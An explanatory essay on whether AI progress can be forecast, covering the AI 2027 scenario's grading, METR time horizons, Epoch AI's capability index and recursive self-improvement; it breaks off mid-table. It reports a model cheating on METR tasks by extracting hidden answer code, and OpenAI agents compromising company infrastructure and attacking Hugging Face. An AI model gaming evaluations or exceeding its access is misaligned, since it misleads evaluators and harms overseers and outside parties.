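*AI 2027* depicts AI advancing from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues applied the same reasoning in April 2026 and said an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if the pace held.

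Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect the 65% pace to hold, because they thought training computation and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly in the following years. When they allowed for this in their model, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI could bring the dates forward by speeding up the research, and the adjusted dates leave out any help it might give with designing and making chips. A single multiplier also stretches the scenario's final year to 18 months. Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2029, later than the 65% calculation implied, but thought superintelligence would follow within about a year.

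A multiplier is also an average over the whole period since April 2025. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. If that is right, the average understates the current speed, at least at that company. Veteran researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come had the same weakness.

### Why the grade improved

By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had added a note that new data put the pace nearer 75%. In August, a fuller grading by the AI Futures Project gave 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%, the more pessimistic figure that Kokotajlo considered.

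The 65% and 75% results don't measure the same things, so the difference between them doesn't show that progress sped up by that much. The August grading left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly, and the late-2025 figures for computing power, where it had done well. The group had good reason to concentrate on recent predictions.

The grade for uplift shows that pace is awkward to measure when a scenario gets its starting point wrong. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers when it was written. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 during a year, but better evidence later showed that it had risen from 1.1 to 1.3. Measured from the scenario's starting point, there would be no progress, even though the excess over 1 had tripled. Something similar happened in 2025. In a reply to a reader,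 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year, which arguably made the grade too harsh.

Averages within a category can also mislead. A reader of Second Thoughts took a figure of 80% to mean that AI companies' revenue was behind the scenario. One of the graders explained that the figure combined revenue, which was ahead, with valuation, which was behind.

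Some of a scenario's errors can't be measured as progress being faster or slower than predicted. *AI 2027* described one American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead in 2025 seemed to be two months at most. In its section on mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, but by August 2026 the group had seen no sign of this. China might do this later, in which case the scenario was early, or it might never do so. A speed multiplier makes sense only while reality roughly follows the scenario's path, so in the graders' method, forecasters check for this before estimating a speed.

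### What the scenario assumes about the future

Grading a scenario is useful because it can establish whether the measured parts have happened faster or slower than predicted. The result is harder to fudge than an estimated percentage of the way to AGI, because the predictions were public before the outcomes. But a pace of 75% doesn't show that the forecasters were too optimistic by the same proportion. They intended *AI 2027* as a fast scenario, so that pace may be close to what they expected.

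The grading also doesn't test the most important part of the scenario, which is how soon superintelligence follows once AI takes over all coding. Two scenarios could have identical figures up to the end of 2026 and both have AI take over all coding in early 2027. Superintelligence could follow within a year in one and after ten years in the other, because they rest on different assumptions about how much computing power will limit AI researchers. Both would have received the same grades in August 2026, so the grades would give no reason to favor either. At 75% of the scenarios' pace, the first gap would become up to 16 months and the second more than 13 years.

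Kokotajlo was encouraged that the method roughly agreed with the group's other ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, but he moved his own date only one month earlier because of it. That small change seems about right. The comparison with *AI 2027* is some evidence about when AI might take over coding, which is close enough in time for the recent pace to be informative. The forecast of what happens afterwards still depends on the assumptions the group wrote into the scenario in 2025.

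## Have measured trends in AI progress been steady enough to extrapolate?

A forecaster who extrapolates the recent pace of AI progress needs a measure that rises steadily. The two most common choices are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Both have risen for years, but both began rising faster around 2024. The best models have also become too capable for METR's older tasks to measure well.

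### How METR times tasks and fits the curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. Each model attempts every task several times.

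METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon at only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Gary Marcus and other critics object that a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, and these figures support them. The curve behind these estimates also implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

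At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them.

METR also replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the choice of success rate matters much more for dates than for claims about pace. The 80% horizon would need 3.4 doublings to grow from 1 hour 10 minutes to 12 hours, so at 89 days per doubling, it would reach 12 hours about ten months after the 50% horizon did.

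### Why there are several doubling times

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days) since 2019. In January 2026, it replaced its 170 tasks with 228 and recalculated the trend (METR, 2026).

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
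| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top right figure partly relies on old results. Both columns show faster growth in recent years, but the new tasks also made growth look faster over the same period. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the original GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

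Time horizons soon grew faster than the seven-month trend. In January 2026, one of the original METR study's lead authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study was published. A seven-month doubling time would have produced 2.4-fold growth. A four-month doubling time, within the range METR had suggested for 2024, would have produced 4.8-fold growth. Extrapolating the recent trend would therefore have given a better forecast, even though that trend was shorter and noisier.

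METR found in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend, with a time horizon of 162 minutes. This was a weak test, because the uncertainty range was 75 to 350 minutes, which is more than two doublings.

Comparing two successive models can be even more misleading. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that a month after making her forecasts, Cotra decided they were too low. The best horizon had risen from about 5 hours to 12 in ten weeks, which implies a doubling every 55 days. But without METR's publicly available tasks, the newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing those tasks makes little difference to most other models, so this would imply a doubling every 134 days.

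### The pace is more certain than the horizon

If every horizon is k times too long, its logarithm is too high by the same amount at every date:

log₂(kH) = log₂H + log₂k

The whole line moves up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same. This matters because METR timed a small group of people, a group that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes as a biased sample.

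In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such problems matter by including the uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is good evidence that a claim about the pace of progress can still be right when the same error would make a claim about AI's current abilities wrong.

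The argument fails if the error grows with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short, and time horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

An error in the horizons also has a fairly small effect on dates. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a date by about three and a half months at the recent pace.

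### Where METR's tasks run out

The January set has 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and METR timed people on only five of them. None takes longer than 30 hours. When a model can do most of the long tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR found an error of this kind in March 2026. Its software had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

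Failures on easy tasks can have a similar effect. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR recalculated the model's 50% horizon as if it had passed all of them, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results lowered the estimate because they made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

*How to game the METR plot* found the opposite problem in an older result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled down the whole curve. According to the same post, METR's data then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

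To check whether training on public tasks had produced the overall trend, METR removed the tasks whose text was public. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%, which suggests that it hadn't. Opus 4.6 had a large drop, which came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, but its check could not rule out training on similar problems.

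The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that METR's data listed as taking 18 hours in its easy version and 10 in its hard one. By METR's own analysis, 80% of estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest listed lengths are especially likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be listed among the longest. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the amount.

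GPT-5.6 Sol then showed that a time horizon can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

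| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 89 days per doubling. METR considers none of these values a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems right for judging whether a model will do the work it is given, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly.

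Since May, METR has warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the January tasks. In September, METR (2026) instead tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks, including one that required it to speed up the training of a small language model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

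### An index with no end point

Epoch AI's index depends less on any one set of tasks. In simplified form, its statistical model explains each benchmark score by the capability C of the AI model and the difficulty D of the benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from many models and benchmarks, so two models can get comparable scores without taking the same tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. When the best models reach full marks on one benchmark, Epoch can use harder ones to compare them.

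Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, so the old one was about 8. An extrapolation of the old rate from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026.

The new rate has held up well. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to estimate the rate, so the test isn't entirely fair, but the index kept rising at almost the same speed for the next nine months.

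We can't use these scores to work out what fraction of the way to AGI we have come. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave C − D and every predicted benchmark score the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving each a would also leave the predictions the same. The index therefore has no maximum to compare the score of 167 with, and no point on it marks the start of AGI.

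Such changes do not affect how two speeds compare. If we doubled the scale, 8 and 15 points a year would become 16 and 30, and the second would still be about 90% faster. The index therefore supports claims about pace but not claims about fractions.

Anthropic uses a similar index for its own models, and the pace has changed again there. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's published figure was 1.7, but it excluded some newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

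Epoch AI's steady line may therefore not yet reflect an acceleration, since public models may show one only after a delay. But Naam thinks much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its competitors, which would not speed up the overall frontier. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

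### How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI models would score on several tests by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13%, but the actual result was 50%, a score they had not expected until about 2025.

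Percentages tend to make steady progress look sudden. In the formula above, the same gain in capability raises a score by only a few points near 0% or 100%, and by many more near 50%. But this explains only part of the forecasters' error on MATH, because even when we convert the scores into capability, they expected about a quarter of the actual gain.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, predicting 57% against a result of about 68%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognition could withstand deliberate tampering, predicting 70% when the best system reached 67%. Their largest error was about what language models could do, which is unsurprising because researchers were putting huge effort into those models at the time.

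The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, when it asked superforecasters and AI experts in a tournament on existential risk to forecast AI scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and when AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute scored the forecasts in 2025 and found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, while the median forecast had been 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

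Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. Improvements in language models drove that progress in every case, so the four errors are not independent.

The institute's newer expert panel seems to have made the same mistake. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, and Naam puts that model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. If he is right, AI had already passed the 3.4 hours that the panel's median expert forecast for the end of the year. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

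Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. The *AI 2027* forecast for a coding benchmark, for example, was too high. Forecasters' record might also have been different on other benchmarks. Test designers favor tasks that current models fail but future ones might do, and companies then train their models on similar problems. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Forecasters could therefore learn to predict faster gains on popular tests without learning much about how quickly AI is improving at everything else.

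### Do the gains appear in real research?

Naam's main objection is that success on tests hasn't carried over to work inside AI companies. He puts the 80% time horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

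Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, like recent hires. Naam says an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave horizons three or four times too long. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, and has found that AI does worse on messy tasks.

Real research tasks have nevertheless shown clear progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed them without human help:

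| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown very slowly could be right, even though these numbers seem to contradict it and could also be right. If we fit METR's kind of curve to the two rows, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents got much better at long tasks, while the length of task that people could confidently hand over barely changed.

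This calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizon lies far outside both. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But the result is a reason to doubt that METR's expectation of similar growth at every level of reliability holds outside its own tests. The 80% trend is more relevant for someone who wants to know when AI can work unsupervised.

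Task length is also only part of what makes research hard. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found a similar contrast between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that software can check may therefore be a poor guide to progress on choosing a research direction.

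### How far ahead extrapolation has worked

The three doubling times that METR published in January can be compared by how much growth each predicts over different periods.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 17 times | about 5,100 times |
| 131 days | 1.6 times | 6.9 times | about 330 times |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | about 48 times |

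A single horizon estimate is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so three months of data can hardly distinguish the three trends. The horizon predicted by the fastest trend is almost five times that predicted by the slowest after one year, and more than a hundred times after three.

For software tasks with checkable results, extrapolation has worked for about a year at a time, and only roughly. METR's long-run trend was too low by a factor of 2.5 after nine months. Extrapolating Epoch AI's index was more accurate, with an error of about a point over 13 months, but an extrapolation from before April 2024 would have failed badly. In both cases the more recent trend gave the better forecast, and the simple extrapolations that failed predicted too little progress.

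There is much less support for extrapolating several years ahead to AGI. METR's record is long enough to test such forecasts, but a change of pace like the one around 2024 would make them badly wrong. Its January tasks can't be used to verify claims about time horizons of months, and the evidence on real research covers less than a year. METR has only recently begun testing tasks that depend on judgment, so those tasks don't have a trend to extrapolate yet.

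## Can the pace of research be predicted at all?

Extrapolating AI progress more than a year or so ahead assumes that researchers will keep advancing at a predictable rate. There are four serious reasons to doubt this: nobody can foresee a discovery in detail, AGI may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, AI may change the speed of its own development, and people may choose to slow it down. These problems affect some kinds of forecast much more than others.

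### Predicting an idea before anyone has it

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. He was mainly attacking grand theories such as Marx's, which held that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps, and the first three do most of the work:

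1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

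Popper defends the second step by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held more generally that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can predict what it will know.

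Popper accepted that some social forecasts are possible. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his concession that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. His argument applies only to developments that new knowledge might influence. AGI forecasts fall within that argument, since few events depend more on new knowledge than the invention of AGI.

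Discoveries can arrive at a regular rate even if nobody can predict any one of them. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at how long well-known conjectures had stayed open. The data closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so about half were still unresolved 117 years after being proposed.

On that curve, the 80% interval for the time to resolve a single new conjecture runs from about 18 years to almost 390. But if there were a thousand such conjectures, mathematicians would resolve about 58 in the next decade, and probably between 48 and 67 if the proofs came independently. Someone could make that forecast without knowing how to prove any of them. The half-life is less certain, because people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that someone eventually solved or that were unusually hard.

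AI research has a similar example in the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% each. METR estimated that every 1% of speed-up took people roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. That estimate is very uncertain, but a forecaster who had it could predict roughly how many hours of work the next 10% would take without knowing which ideas would succeed.

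Popper's second argument is harder to answer. He distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can change or reverse when their underlying conditions change. The rate at which mathematicians settle conjectures is a trend, and its conditions are changing. Scientific American reports that language models now help mathematicians with the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions. In at least two cases, a model produced a valid, original proof of a previously unsolved problem with little human input. A half-life calculated from several centuries of human work may therefore be too long for the next decade. Measured trends in AI capabilities also changed speed around 2024.

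Popper's main argument most weakens claims that depend on the content of future discoveries. To say that AI is 80% of the way to AGI, someone has to know what the remaining 20% consists of. To say which of two milestones will come first, they may need to know which one requires a new idea. A claim about pace requires knowing only the rate of progress, so the main argument doesn't apply to it, though the point about trends applies in full.

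### How many ideas are missing?

Several leading researchers think AGI requires at least one idea nobody has found yet. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, and that AI needs to learn how the physical world works. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that scaling up current methods would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said around the same time that AGI was roughly a decade away, partly because models can't keep learning from experience. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs.

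Dwarkesh Patel gave human-like learning on the job only even odds by 2032 because he saw no obvious way to add it to current models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next one, and no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

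Patel also points out that simple ideas can take years to work. Training models on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers sounds straightforward, but two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model to rely on that method. He expects some warning before continual learning works well, because companies will probably release a poor version first.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap may be a matter of degree. In his view, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting efficiently. Models can already be trained on feedback in a comparable way, but they are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples. Both weaknesses are shrinking. If Greenblatt is right, closing the gap may take a long series of improvements rather than a new idea.

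Gary Marcus told a Royal Society audience that the "scaling laws" linking more data and computation to better models are only observations, like Moore's law, and that Moore's law ran out, R&D World reports. He also cited Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had become skeptical of language models. Sutton's opinion carries some weight because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" had argued that general methods using ever more computation win in the end. Marcus is right that scaling laws don't guarantee continued progress. But he also argued that scaling was already failing, citing in part the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same speed for the following year.

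Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues instead that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while "Eureka" moments such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Anthropic concedes that good research judgment might not come from more computation and data. In that case, progress could stall until someone found a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer. The company considers this unlikely because none of its measurements has leveled off yet.

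Sarma and colleagues show how much this disagreement affects predicted dates for AGI. They associate the view that current designs are nearly sufficient with AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. People who think a few targeted innovations are needed tend to predict the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will reach a fundamental limit tend to predict the 2050s or later.

### A worked example with two breakthroughs

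Suppose AGI needs exactly two more breakthroughs, and they arrive at random, one every two years on average. The average wait is four years, but the 80% interval runs from about one year to about eight.

Suppose researchers make the first breakthrough. The field is now "half way" in that it has one of the two ideas it needs. The average remaining wait is two years, and the 80% interval runs from 0.2 to 4.6 years. This interval is shorter than before, but its upper end is 22 times its lower end, up from about seven times at the start. The wait has become harder to predict relative to its length, even though the forecaster knows exactly what fraction of the breakthroughs researchers have made.

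If another five years pass without the second breakthrough, the expected wait is still two years, because in this model the chance of a breakthrough doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited. So a forecaster could correctly say "half way, and about two years to go" every year for a decade.

The uncertainty is much smaller if progress consists of many small discoveries. In each row below, the average wait is four years, and the discoveries again arrive independently at a known average rate.

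| Discoveries needed | Average time between them | 80% interval for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 0.4 to 9.2 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.1 to 7.8 years |
| 10 | about 5 months | 2.5 to 5.7 years |
| 82 | about 18 days | 3.4 to 4.6 years |

With 82 discoveries, as in the speedrun, unusually short and long delays mostly cancel out. Whether anyone can predict the pace of research therefore depends largely on whether the remaining progress to AGI looks more like the second row or the fourth.

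Nobody knows how many breakthroughs AGI needs or how often they arrive. The past rate depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If only the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 count, the rate is one every seven years. Including ideas such as training on human feedback and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, might raise it to one every year and a half. If AGI needs two more breakthroughs, the average wait is 14 years at the first rate and three at the second.

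Greenblatt thinks AI will probably automate all of AI research before it can learn from experience as efficiently as the best humans. If so, AI could help find the missing ideas, and the rate at which people found ideas in the past would be a poor guide to the future rate.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish evidence that this has started. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

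Some of its evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup has risen from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup. But the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs are getting 52 times faster.

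The evidence about research judgment is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models might therefore help researchers avoid mistakes, but replacing the researchers' judgment with theirs would often make things worse.

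OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

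Helping with most of the work may not speed up the whole by much. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers, which says that the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole process becomes 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the process would be only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

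Sarma and colleagues add that companies might need more automation just to keep progress going at its current speed. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do far more of the research each year without progress visibly speeding up.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or the number of human researchers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better AI raises the productivity of research, more productive research improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Whether progress accelerates depends on how strong the whole loop is.

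They multiply three quantities:

- The first is how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. They estimate this at about 1, since both have been roughly tripling each year.
- The second is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's index. Almost no direct evidence exists for this one.
- The third is how many points AI gains from better algorithms. They estimate 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

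Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. With their estimates, that happens only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Their rough estimate is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI had since made engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point would correspond to a 9% gain in productivity, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

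Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop probably isn't strong enough yet. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers are only one input to research, so the true number may be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect is growing. The published data can't rule out that productivity doubled over just the last four of those 16 points, in which case the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.

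In a note about the paper, METR (2026) says that two of its authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration either. They consider several possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

An acceleration can be large without sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to describe whether each improvement leads to larger or smaller improvements later. If each gain leads to a further gain half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the original gain. At 80% the total is five times the original, and at 90% it is ten times. The total has no limit once the reproduction number reaches 1.

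A reproduction number of one half could produce the rough doubling in speed that METR estimated for Anthropic's progress, so that estimate doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Small changes matter much more near the threshold. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 to 10. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first rise would badly underestimate the effect of the second. The paper also warns that AI development could pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration.

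AI might instead run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. They credit Karpathy, the mathematician Terence Tao and others with observing that AI can contribute to frontier research but picks only the low-hanging fruit. If that stays true, AI may speed up research only temporarily.

An order claim is unaffected if AI speeds up progress toward both milestones equally, but Cunningham and colleagues think that abilities whose results software can check, such as programming and mathematics, are likely to accelerate before broader ones. A forecaster who expected AI to master ordinary office work before it solved long-standing mathematical problems could get the order wrong. Feedback is a more serious problem for gap claims, because the speed of progress between two late milestones may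 be very different from any speed measured so far.

### Slowing down on purpose

The pace of research also depends on what companies and governments allow. Gear Live (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it uses for training models because its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. The Associated Press reports that the company paused training of its latest models again in late September.

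Earlier that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. In June, Anthropic had said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It didn't promise to stop alone, arguing that doing so would mostly change which company was ahead. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

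Politics can slow AI without any agreement between companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

The effect of a slowdown on a forecast depends on what slows down. Suppose that, at full speed, AI would be able to help create a dangerous pathogen in 18 months and design defenses against it in 24.

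| Policy | Dangerous ability | Defense | Result |
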